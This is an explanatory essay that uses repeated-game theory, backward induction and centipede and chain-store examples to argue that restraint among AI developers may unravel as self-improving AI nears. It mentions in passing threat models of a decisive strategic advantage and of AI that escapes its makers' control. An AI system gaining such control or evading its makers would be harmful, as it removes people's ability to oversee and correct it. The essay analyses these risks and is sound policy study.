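# Why cooperation on AI restraint may unravel as self-improving AI approaches

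## Rivals, restraint and the shadow of the future

The endgame argument applies game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to cooperation between rivals who are building artificial intelligence. Companies or states that expect to deal with each other for years can hold back from a dangerous step, because whoever takes it first loses the other side's restraint afterwards. According to the argument, this stops working when the step is the one that lets AI systems build better AI systems. A rival who gets there first may never need anyone's restraint again, and so has nothing to lose by going ahead. If everybody can see that moment coming, nobody has much reason to hold back in the months before it either.

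### The step and the prize

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and they increasingly use those systems to do their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still made most of the decisions about what to work on, and Anthropic wrote that its systems could not yet design and develop their own successors without human involvement.

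That point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was saying that it had started to happen across the industry (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

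Restraint means not taking a step toward self-improving AI that a developer could take, or taking it more slowly. For example, a developer might keep people in charge of research directions or delay a training run until safety work has caught up. Defection means taking the step while the rival holds back. If both take it, restraint has collapsed and they are in an open race, in which every rival develops as fast as it can.

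The reason to defect is the lasting advantage that the first to reach self-improving AI might gain. Commercially, this would be a lead that keeps growing, because the better system also does the next round of research faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a far more drastic form, the belief that sufficiently advanced AI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take control over everyone else, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The paper argues against this view and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. But many influential people hold the view, and a rival who holds it will act on it whether or not it is true.

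Restraint does appeal to AI developers. In 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. That condition is hard to meet. Anthropic itself describes the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead.

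### One round

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of a situation in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. Two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented it around 1950. Two players choose at the same time, each without knowing what the other will do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod gives the payoffs in dollars, but his numbers can also apply to AI developers if they are read as scores for how well each side does.

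| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 5 for the rival |
| **Developer defects** | 5 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival restrains, the developer gets 3 by restraining and 5 by defecting. If the rival defects, the developer gets 0 by restraining and 1 by defecting. The developer therefore does better by defecting, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs and makes the same decision, so both get 1 when they could both have had 3.

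Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If a developer switches to restraint while its rival defects, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't change this unless someone can enforce the promise.

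Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the AI companies believe they are in this situation. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the two sides sabotage each other although cooperation would bring both the most growth.

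Others reject the model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to the racers that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can be confident that the other will. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion by varying the probability that the winner loses control of its own AI. While that probability is low, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but above a certain value mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even in a single round. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds its model from four quantities: the front-runner's lead, the value of winning, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty of the technology.

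The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a working assumption here, not a finding. It is useful because it is harder to solve than a trust dilemma, where the rivals mainly need reassurance. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would each cheat even with perfect reassurance, so something outside the single round has to stop them.

### The same round again and again

The prospect of future rounds can restrain the rivals. AI companies release models several times a year and watch each other do it, and states deal with each other for as long as they exist. So suppose the rivals play the same round repeatedly, and each time they can take some step toward self-improving AI. The single round is then the stage game of a repeated game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that repetition lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves, which gives the other a reason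 to cooperate.

How strong a reason depends on how much the players care about later rounds. People generally prefer a gain now to the same gain later, and a company with impatient investors may prefer it strongly. Besides, the later round may never come. The company may go bankrupt or a new government may tear up its predecessor's policies. The discount factor combines these considerations into one number between 0 and 1, which is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one:

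discount factor = patience × chance that another round comes

A developer that values next round's gains at 95 percent of this round's, and sees a 95 percent chance that there will be a next round, has a discount factor of about 0.9. If it comes to think that the chance of another round is only 42 percent, its discount factor drops to about 0.4, even though it is as patient as before.

Now give both players a trigger strategy, a rule of cooperating until the other defects and then punishing. In the harshest version, the "grim trigger", the punishment is to defect in every round from then on. Write the discount factor as δ. The round after this one counts δ times as much as this one, the round after that δ², and so on. A developer that restrains throughout, facing a rival that does the same, collects

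3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A developer that defects now collects 5 once. The rival then punishes forever, and both get 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as defection when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) leaves 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains at once. The bottom is the difference between the defector's payoff in the one good round and its payoff in each bad round that follows. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

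| Discount factor | Total from restraint | Total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |

At 0.9, restraint is worth far more than defection. Of its 30 points, 27 are continuation value, which is what a player expects to gain from all later rounds. Defection gains 2 points today but cuts the continuation value from 27 to 9, a loss of 18. At 0.4, defection still gains 2 points today but loses only 1.33 later, so a calculating developer defects. The threshold is 0.5, which means that perfectly patient players can sustain restraint as long as the chance of meeting again is at least 50%.

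A threat deters only if the other side believes it. The grim trigger's threat is credible because once both players have started defecting, neither can do better by stopping alone, so carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's own interest. But the punishment is permanent, so a single accident or misread signal about what a rival is training ends restraint for good.

Gentler rules than the grim trigger can also sustain restraint, but only if developers give more weight to the future. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a developer could alternate, defecting for 5 in one round and restraining for 0 in the next while the rival retaliates. With a discount factor of 0.6, which is comfortably above the grim trigger's threshold, alternating is worth about 7.8, compared with 7.5 for steady restraint. With these payoffs, tit for tat needs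 a discount factor of at least two-thirds to sustain restraint.

### What Axelrod meant

Axelrod's 1984 book made tit for tat famous. He had invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It won again in a second tournament with many more entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defected first, it answered defection promptly, it went back to cooperating afterwards, and it was simple enough for the other player to understand.

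In Axelrod's account, cooperation is stable only if the "shadow of the future", the influence of expected later rounds on what a player does now, is large enough. The players must have a large enough chance of meeting again, and they must not discount that next meeting too heavily. The discount factor is the chance of meeting again multiplied by the weight players give the next meeting. The players do not need to trust each other, exchange promises or have an authority above them.

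Axelrod's best-known illustration is the trench warfare of the First World War. Along parts of the western front, soldiers refrained from shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same, against orders from their own high commands. They could easily have shelled the road that brought up the enemy's rations, but they mostly left it alone because the enemy would have cut off theirs in return. Axelrod argues that this restraint held because the same small units faced each other for long stretches, so a unit that broke the understanding would still be there the next week to suffer for it. He applies the same reasoning to diamond markets, where dealers exchange goods worth millions of dollars on a handshake, and to arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union.

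The trenches are encouraging for anyone who hopes for restraint between AI developers, since those soldiers had less reason to like each other than Anthropic and OpenAI do. But the soldiers' restraint depended on retaliation always being possible. Neither side could use a quiet day to put itself permanently out of range of the other's guns.

It was also quick, which Axelrod strongly emphasizes. The sooner a player can detect a defection, the sooner the next move comes, and the longer the shadow of the future. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that the rival needs n rounds to notice a defection. The developer then collects 5 in each of those rounds before punishment begins, and the condition for restraint changes from δ ≥ 0.5 to δⁿ ≥ 0.5. Restraint requires a discount factor of at least about 0.71 if noticing takes two rounds, and 0.84 if it takes four. Even the developer with a discount factor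 of 0.9, who lost 18 points to gain 2 when the rival noticed immediately, will defect if the secret can last seven rounds.

Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and companies do not publish what their unreleased models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If a firm's progress stays hidden until deployment, waiting longer to deploy lets it build a bigger lead before the other can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

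### What the folk theorem promises

The trigger-strategy calculation is one case of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If a pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than that player could secure against the worst the other can do, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces the same average payoffs, provided the game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough.

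In the present game a developer can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so any achievable pair of averages can be sustained if both are above 1. The rivals could both restrain in every round and get 3 each, or take turns defecting and average about 2.5 each. The arrangement can also be lopsided. If developer A restrains in every round while developer B defects in every third round, A averages 2 and B about 3.67. This is a bad deal for A, who will still stick to it if the alternative is 1 per round forever.

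Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient or impatient the rivals are. If each expects the other to race in every round whatever happens, each does best to race. The folk theorem shows that restraint can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach or how two rivals stuck in a race might get out of it. Repeated interaction between AI developers therefore makes cooperation possible but isn't enough to predict it.

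Recent models of AI competition support this. Drew Fudenberg, who with Eric Maskin proved some of the strongest versions of the folk theorem, finds the same ambiguity in his work with Koh. In their model, two firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk grows as capabilities move ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so the same two firms, with the same profits and the same risk, could settle into either. Root's results for the United States and China are less encouraging. Repeated-game dynamics are among the factors that intensify competition in his model, and conditions for cooperation appear only once he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

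The theorem assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. Axelrod attaches the same condition to his own account, because players have no reason to cooperate in a round they know is the last. That removes their reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Companies and states normally have no known last round, but they do if the endgame argument is right.

### The endgame argument

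It has five premises.

1. Fear of losing the other's future cooperation is what sustains restraint. Neither law nor conscience would be enough without it.
2. One step makes the winner independent of that cooperation. Whoever reaches self-improving AI first gains the prize, and after that a rival's decision to race no longer does the winner any harm.
3. The players can tell when the step is near.
4. They reason backward from the step, and each expects the other to do so.
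5. At the last step, defecting is best whatever the rival does.

The conclusion is that restraint fails at the step, and then before it.

The earlier numbers illustrate the argument. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 resists a temptation worth 2 because yielding would lose it 18 in later rounds. At the step, that loss disappears, since the winner no longer depends on what the rival does in those rounds. Only the single-round payoffs matter then, and defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The prize therefore undermines restraint by removing the punishment, even if it doesn't enlarge the temptation. In the round before the step, each developer knows that the other will defect at the step whatever happens now, so restraint brings no later reward and defecting is again the better choice. The same reasoning applies to each earlier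 round, back to the present.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two blunter versions of this argument in order to disagree with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because "breakout" is too easy and a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and can still fire after being attacked. In Ash's view, building an AI weapon is the same act as firing it, and a country that held back would be unable to retaliate.

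Aschenbrenner and Ash both describe the step itself. Restraint fails there if only the fear of retaliation was sustaining it, the prize puts the winner beyond retaliation, and defecting is then the better move whatever the rival does. The claim that restraint fails *beforehand* requires much more. The rivals must recognize that the step is approaching while there are still rounds left in which to defect, and each must believe that the other has recognized it and drawn the same conclusion. In its strict form, the claim requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

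Some of that knowledge is already public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, opens by noting that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge of a possible need for coordination. It may well do so, but every company also learns from the same sentence that its rivals think the step could be near. Clark estimates a better-than-even chance that the step comes by the end of 2028. That leaves a substantial chance that it comes later, and nobody can work out from the estimate which training run would be the last one before the prize.

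## Backward induction from a known last round

Suppose the developers did know which training run would be the last before the prize. Game theorists had worked out what follows from a known last round long before anyone applied the idea to AI. They used backward induction, which means working out the last move first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start.

### Three rounds, then any number

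The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector whose rival gets 0. The rivals play exactly three rounds, both know this, and each sees what the other did after every round. For simple arithmetic, assume they value all three rounds equally.

Nothing follows round three, so it is a single-round dilemma in which each developer does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. Two developers will therefore defect in round three whether they restrained themselves or betrayed each other in the first two rounds.

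In round two, each developer therefore knows that it will get 1 point in round three whatever either of them does now. Its total from round two onward is its round-two payoff plus 1.

| Developer's total from round two on | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Developer defects** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Defection is better by 2 points in the left column and by 1 in the right, just as in a single round, because adding the same number to every cell cannot change which choice is better. In round one, adding 2 to every cell leaves defection better by the same margins. Each developer finishes with 3 points, whereas restraint in every round would have given each 9.

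The same step works for any known number of rounds. Suppose that rivals defect throughout any game of n rounds, whatever happened before it. A game of n + 1 rounds is then one round of the dilemma followed by n rounds that bring each player n points regardless. Adding n to every cell leaves defection better, so the rivals defect in the first round too. Since the claim is true for one round, it is true for any known number. Over a hundred rounds, each developer collects 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only shrinks the number added to each cell.

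This result is surprising given the folk theorem, under which patient rivals can sustain restraint indefinitely if there is no last round. If equally patient rivals know the game will end after a thousand rounds, they cannot sustain restraint for even one round.

### Why the threat of punishment loses its force

A developer could still announce a grim trigger, which in round two means threatening to defect in round three if the rival defects now. The threat is credible but doesn't deter the rival, because the developer will defect in round three anyway. For the same reason, the rival cannot believe the developer's promise to reward restraint now with restraint in round three.

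Game theorists test threats and promises by asking whether the players' strategies are subgame perfect, a standard the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point on. Strategies are subgame perfect if they are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those the players would reach only if somebody departed from the plan. An ordinary equilibrium, by contrast, can rest on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out, as long as nobody tests it.

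*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that all equilibria of the finite dilemma, even ordinary ones, lead to defection in every round. If an equilibrium included any restraint, there would be a last round in which somebody restrained. A player who restrains in that round could gain at once by defecting. In any remaining rounds, the plan gives that player only 1 per round, which the player can secure anyway by defecting throughout. The player would therefore do better by departing from the plan, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

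Subgame perfection matters more where punishment hurts the punisher. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centers may not want to do it when the time comes, because sabotage would hurt the state itself and invite retaliation. Selten's best-known example has this structure.

### The chain-store paradox

In Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), a chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local firm can open a competing shop. The firms decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. A firm that stays out gets 1, and the chain gets 5 from that town. If the firm enters, the chain can accept the competition, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

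The chain would like a reputation for price wars, but after the twentieth town there are no more competitors to deter. The chain would lose 2 points and gain nothing by fighting a price war there, so it will accept the competitor, and the firm, expecting this, will enter. The nineteenth firm can work this out. A price war in its town would not keep the twentieth firm out, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so all 20 firms enter and the chain collects 40 points.

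If the threat had worked from the beginning, the chain would have collected 100. If it had fought the first eleven firms and deterred the remaining nine, it would still have come out ahead, with 45.

Selten accepted the reasoning but thought that well-informed players could not be expected to follow it, and he called this disagreement between theory and plausible play disturbing. Rosenthal's (1981) *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* describes the opposing intuition that an aggressive response may well deter entry until late in the game. A potential entrant does better to stay out if it puts the chance of a price war even slightly above one half.

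Selten's explanation was that people make decisions at three levels of rationality, so a person can understand the rational solution and still not act on it. He also considered whether players acquire new motives during a game. He thought this was a reasonable explanation of cooperation in the finite prisoner's dilemma but a less satisfactory one for the chain store game, where the store meets each local firm only once and so has no partner to become loyal to.

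### A pot that grows while both wait

Rosenthal's paper also introduced the centipede game, now the standard test case for backward induction. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, describes it with two stacks of coins. Ann has $2 in one stack and $1 in the other. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or pass both to him. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and Bob faces the same choice. If Bob passes too, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack and Ann chooses for the last time. If she passes again, the larger stack grows by another $2 and Bob has to take it.

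| How the game ends | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at once | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| Ann passes, Bob takes | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| Both pass, Ann takes | $4 | $3 | $7 |
| Nobody takes until the end | $3 | $6 | $9 |

On her last turn Ann prefers $4 to $3, so she takes. Bob expects this, so he takes $4 before she can, rather than get $3 later. Ann expects Bob to do that, so she takes $2 at once rather than end up with $1. Together they get $3 when they could have had $9. Real players usually pass for at least a few turns.

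A race toward a growing prize has some of the same features. While two AI developers hold back, safety research continues and the eventual benefits of a system that works as intended may grow. Both would gain from waiting, but each would rather be the first to stop. Taking the prize can also be final, for example if it puts the winner beyond the loser's reach.

AI development also differs greatly from this game. Ann and Bob take turns and see every move, while AI developers act at the same time and can conceal what they are training. Ann knows exactly what is in each stack, but developers are unsure what they would win. Taking always succeeds, whereas a training run can fail or produce a system that nobody controls. The most important difference is how much a player loses by waiting too long. Ann loses only $1 if she passes and Bob takes, so passing is worthwhile if she thinks there is at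 least a one-in-three chance that he will pass back. If being beaten to the coins would instead cost her $10, she would need to be about 86 percent sure that he would pass back. If the prize is as decisive as some of the racers believe, developers are closer to this second case, and far less suspicion of their rivals would be enough to make them abandon restraint.

### What the proof takes for granted

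The three-round proof assumed that the players know the number of rounds and a good deal about each other. In round three, a developer needs to understand only its own payoffs. In round two, it must also know that its rival is rational, or it could not be sure that the rival will defect in round three. In round one, it must also know that the rival knows the developer is rational. Each additional round adds another layer of knowledge, so a 20-round game requires 19 layers. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of both the number of rounds and the players' rationality, which covers games of any length.

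*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that very small departures from common knowledge of the game's length can make cooperation possible again. The backward induction proof also requires a stage game with only one equilibrium. If the last round could end in either a good equilibrium or a bad one, the players could make the good one conditional on earlier restraint, which would give them a reason to show restraint in earlier rounds.

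Even when all these conditions hold at the start, the players' knowledge of each other must also withstand whatever happens during the game.

### What to believe after a surprise

Suppose the rival restrains in round one of the three-round dilemma. According to the proof, a rational rival would not have done that. The developer now has to decide what to expect in round two.

The developer could treat the rival's unexpected move as a mistake. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes this approach, in which a player regards an unexpected move as uninformative and keeps believing that everybody will behave rationally from then on. Backward induction then works as before. Alternatively, the developer can look for a reason behind the move. Perhaps the rival does not reason backward, or doubts that the developer does, or hopes to start a period of cooperation.

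These possibilities can change what the developer should do. Suppose the rival either copies the developer's last move, as tit for tat does, or defects from now on. Against the copying type, restraining in round two and defecting in round three brings 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both brings 5 + 1 = 6. Against the defecting type, restraining first brings 1 point, while defecting in both brings 2. The developer should therefore restrain in round two if it thinks the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of being the copying type. A rival who foresees this has a good reason to restrain in round one, even if it is perfectly rational and intends to defect later. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) describes this loop, in which a player departs from backward induction because of how it expects the other player to react.

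Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, were among the critics who developed the objection. Sugden (1991) later restated it for a three-move centipede, arguing that if rationality is common knowledge, the first player cannot work out what would happen after a pass, because the other player would have to explain a move that both know to be impossible. Weakening knowledge to belief makes the question answerable, but the answer depends on how people expect an *irrational* player to behave, which a theory of rational choice does not cover. With Brandenburger's coins, Bob should pass if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ann will pass on her last turn. In Sugden's version, where waiting is more rewarding, any chance above one in ten is enough.

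Philip Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that any player can consult for the rational move, and asks whether it could ever recommend anything other than backward induction. Such a book is hard to write because it must also advise a player whose opponent has just ignored it. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible play of a game. Because this common belief can break down during play, departing from subgame perfection can be rational, even for players who all believed in each other's rationality at the start.

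### Aumann's theorem and Binmore's reply

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. In such a game, players move one at a time and see every earlier move, so the theorem covers the centipede and the chain store but does not directly cover the repeated dilemma, where both players choose at once. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) adds the condition that the game has no relevant ties, meaning roughly that no player has to choose between outcomes of equal value.

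Critics objected that Aumann's definition of rationality requires players to choose rationally even at points they know the game will never reach. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) answered with a proof that requires rationality only at the turns that actually occur, so it doesn't depend on what players would do after an unexpected move. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at those turns, and consider the latest turn the game could reach. If it is Ann's last turn, then Bob passed to her knowing that the game would go no further. He gets $3 by passing but would have gotten $4 by taking, so his pass was irrational. The latest possible turn must therefore be an earlier one, and repeating the argument leaves only Ann's first turn.

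In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Ken Binmore objects to that omission, though he grants that the conclusion follows from the premises. Ann takes $2 because of what she predicts Bob would do if she passed. Binmore argues that if the theory cannot predict Bob's response, it gives no grounds for calling her choice rational. He thinks Bob would be foolish to ignore the evidence that a pass provides. He also defends an equilibrium in which Bob would pass with a probability of one in three. Ann still takes at once, but she would do equally well by passing, so rationality doesn't require her to take.

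Brandenburger's survey supports Binmore on the importance of surprises. If players have only ordinary probabilities, common belief in rationality does not guarantee that Ann takes at once in the centipede. Bob may be certain that she will, in which case his own plan doesn't affect what he expects to earn, and he can rationally plan to pass. If Ann expects him to pass, she passes too. To rule this out, theorists have to give Bob a backup belief about what it would mean if Ann passed. With such backup beliefs, common belief in rationality does make Ann take at once. In some other games even this is not enough, and the players must also be able to consider every belief the other might hold.

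Aumann and Binmore are partly answering different questions. Aumann's theorem is correct, but he has compared its central assumption to the ideal gas of physics, a condition real cases rarely meet. Binmore is right that players who have to decide what to do need more than the theorem, because their decision depends on how the other side would respond to a move the theorem excludes.

### How much of the unraveling survives

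None of these objections applies to defection in the last round, which is the better choice whatever the rival does and so requires no beliefs about the rival. Defection in the round before requires only that each developer expects the other to defect in the last round whatever happens before it. Each earlier round requires another layer of beliefs about beliefs, and the developers have to keep those beliefs even after moves that contradict them. If AI developers knew that the decisive training run was next month, backward induction would be a strong reason to expect defection then and a fairly strong reason to expect it this month, but a weak reason to expect restraint to have collapsed two years earlier.

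Rosenthal shows how quickly small doubts can weaken the backward induction argument. In his longer centipede game, players sometimes make the worse choice, and they do so more often when they lose less by it. On the last move, the chance of passing, which is the cooperative choice, is 10 percent. A player on the move before therefore loses less by passing, and the chance rises to 22 percent. It keeps rising with each step back, and passing becomes certain before the reasoning reaches the first move. The numbers are only Rosenthal's illustration, but uncertainty about the end of the game makes cooperation at the start more attractive, which is the opposite of unraveling.

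The critics show that rational players may cooperate early, not that they will. A developer convinced that its rival will defect next month still does best to defect now, even if no sound proof supports that conviction. Early restraint may not be reassuring either. Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann and Bob are both rational, and each believes that the other is, yet Ann passes on her first turn as a bluff. She intends to take the larger stack as soon as it comes back to her, but she believes that Bob thinks there is an even chance she will pass again. Passing would then be worth $4.50 to him on average, while taking would be worth only $4.

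## A prize that puts the winner beyond retaliation

The three-round dilemma ends after round three and the chain store's game ends after the twentieth town, whatever the players do. Self-improving AI would end the game only if a developer built it. The centipede game is closer to the AI case because a player can end it by taking the coins, but the umpire stops play after a fixed number of turns if nobody takes them.

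### An end on a date and an end caused by a move

Suppose two developers know they will stop dealing with each other on a certain day, and neither can change the date. Neither can later punish the other for defecting on that day, and defecting against a restrained rival still gains 2 points, as on any other day.

Defecting is more attractive when a player's own move can end the game. The defector may win the prize on top of its 5 points for the round, and if it wins, the rival's retaliation no longer hurts it. But a developer that takes the step and fails is still in the game, and its rival is now racing against it.

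If the game ends only when one rival makes a certain move, the rivals can avoid that end by never making the move. There is then no last round, which the proof for a fixed number of rounds needs as its starting point. Restraint unravels only if the move will at some point become so tempting that one of them is bound to make it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that standard repeated games ignore this kind of ending, since AGI is a one-time event that ends the game. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace in every round. The chance that AGI arrives is the same in each round whatever they choose, so they cannot delay it by holding back together, and neither can bring it about by defecting. Acceleration affects only which country gets AGI and how dangerous it is. If AGI is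 unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, a grim trigger sustains restraint however large the first-mover advantage, provided that mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But the endgame argument depends on the chance of arrival rising over time, and Abraham and colleagues leave changes in that chance to future work.

### One attempt at the prize

The following numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. With the same payoffs as before and a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 to each developer and an open race is worth 10. The prize is a permanent advantage worth 10 points per round, or 100 in total after discounting.

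A developer that defects while its rival restrains collects 5 now. It wins the prize with probability q, starting next round. If it fails, the open race begins next round instead. Defection is therefore worth

5 + 0.9 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 81q.

Restraint holds as long as this is no more than 30, which requires q to be at most 16/81, or about 0.20. A developer will hold back if it sees a one-in-ten chance of winning and defect if it sees a one-in-four chance.

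Certain success would add 81 points to the value of defecting. Of these, 18 are points the developer would otherwise have lost to the rival's retaliation, and the other 63 come from being better off than under restraint. The size of the prize matters a great deal, because if winning only protected the developer from retaliation, so that it went on earning 3 per round, it would defect only if its chance of success were above 0.89.

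| Value of the prize | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 30 (the winner only escapes punishment) | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the winner's advantage close to infinity. It concludes that the United States and China each have an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other can deploy one. This conclusion depends heavily on the size of the prize, because with a prize that large, almost any chance of success is enough to break restraint. The political scientist James Fearon rejects the assumption of such a large advantage for states with nuclear weapons. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI would leave the great powers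 as vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons as they are now. Karl Mueller, another contributor, emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Likewise, the value of the prize and the chance of winning it in the example are the developer's own estimates.

Axelrod's usual remedy, a longer shadow of the future, does little here. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to almost 1 raises the threshold only from 0.20 to 0.22, because a more patient developer cares more about both losing the rival's cooperation and gaining an advantage that lasts forever.

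Patience can even make a developer defect at a lower chance of success. Suppose the step is expensive at first, as a large training run is, so that a defector gets 1 point in the first round instead of 5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.5 then restrains itself until its chance of success reaches 0.44, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 only until 0.25. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time, in which agents lost more through conflict the more they valued the future.

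Slow detection lowers the threshold too. If the rival needs two rounds to notice a defection, the defector gets two attempts at the prize before the race begins. It will then defect if each attempt has more than about a 9 percent chance of success.

### How restraint unravels

Now suppose the chance of success rises over four rounds, from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.15 and finally 0.25, and both developers know this in advance. The table gives the value of each choice to a developer whose rival restrains itself in the current round.

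| Chance of success | Restraint that lasts for good | Restraint now, open race from next round | Defection now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 12 | 18.05 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 12 | 22.1 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 12 | 26.15 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 12 | 34.25 |

Restraint must fail at 0.25 because defecting is worth more than even permanent restraint. Defecting is also the better response to a rival that defects, so both developers defect, and the resulting open race is worth 10 to each.

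In the round before, when the chance is 0.15, both developers expect an open race from the next round. Holding back is therefore worth 3 points now plus 0.9 × 10 for the race, or 12 in total. Defecting would be worth 14 even with no chance of winning the prize, so both defect. Restraint is then worth only 12 at 0.10 as well, so they defect there too, and likewise at 0.05. In all three rounds, the developers would have held back if they had expected restraint to last.

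For cooperation to unravel this way, the chance of success has to keep rising while both developers hold back. This could happen if chips become cheaper, other researchers publish useful results, or existing models take over more AI research. If joint restraint kept the chance at 0.15, the developers would never reach the round in which restraint must fail, and each could expect a payoff of 30. Pacing alone would delay that round but not prevent it, because the chance would still reach 0.25 unless something else changed.

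Real developers have no such timetable. A developer might think that restraint will last with probability p, and that otherwise an open race will begin next round. If its rival is holding back now, holding back too is worth

3 + 0.9 × [30p + 10(1 − p)] = 12 + 18p.

This is at least as good as defecting if

p ≥ (2 + 81q) / 18.

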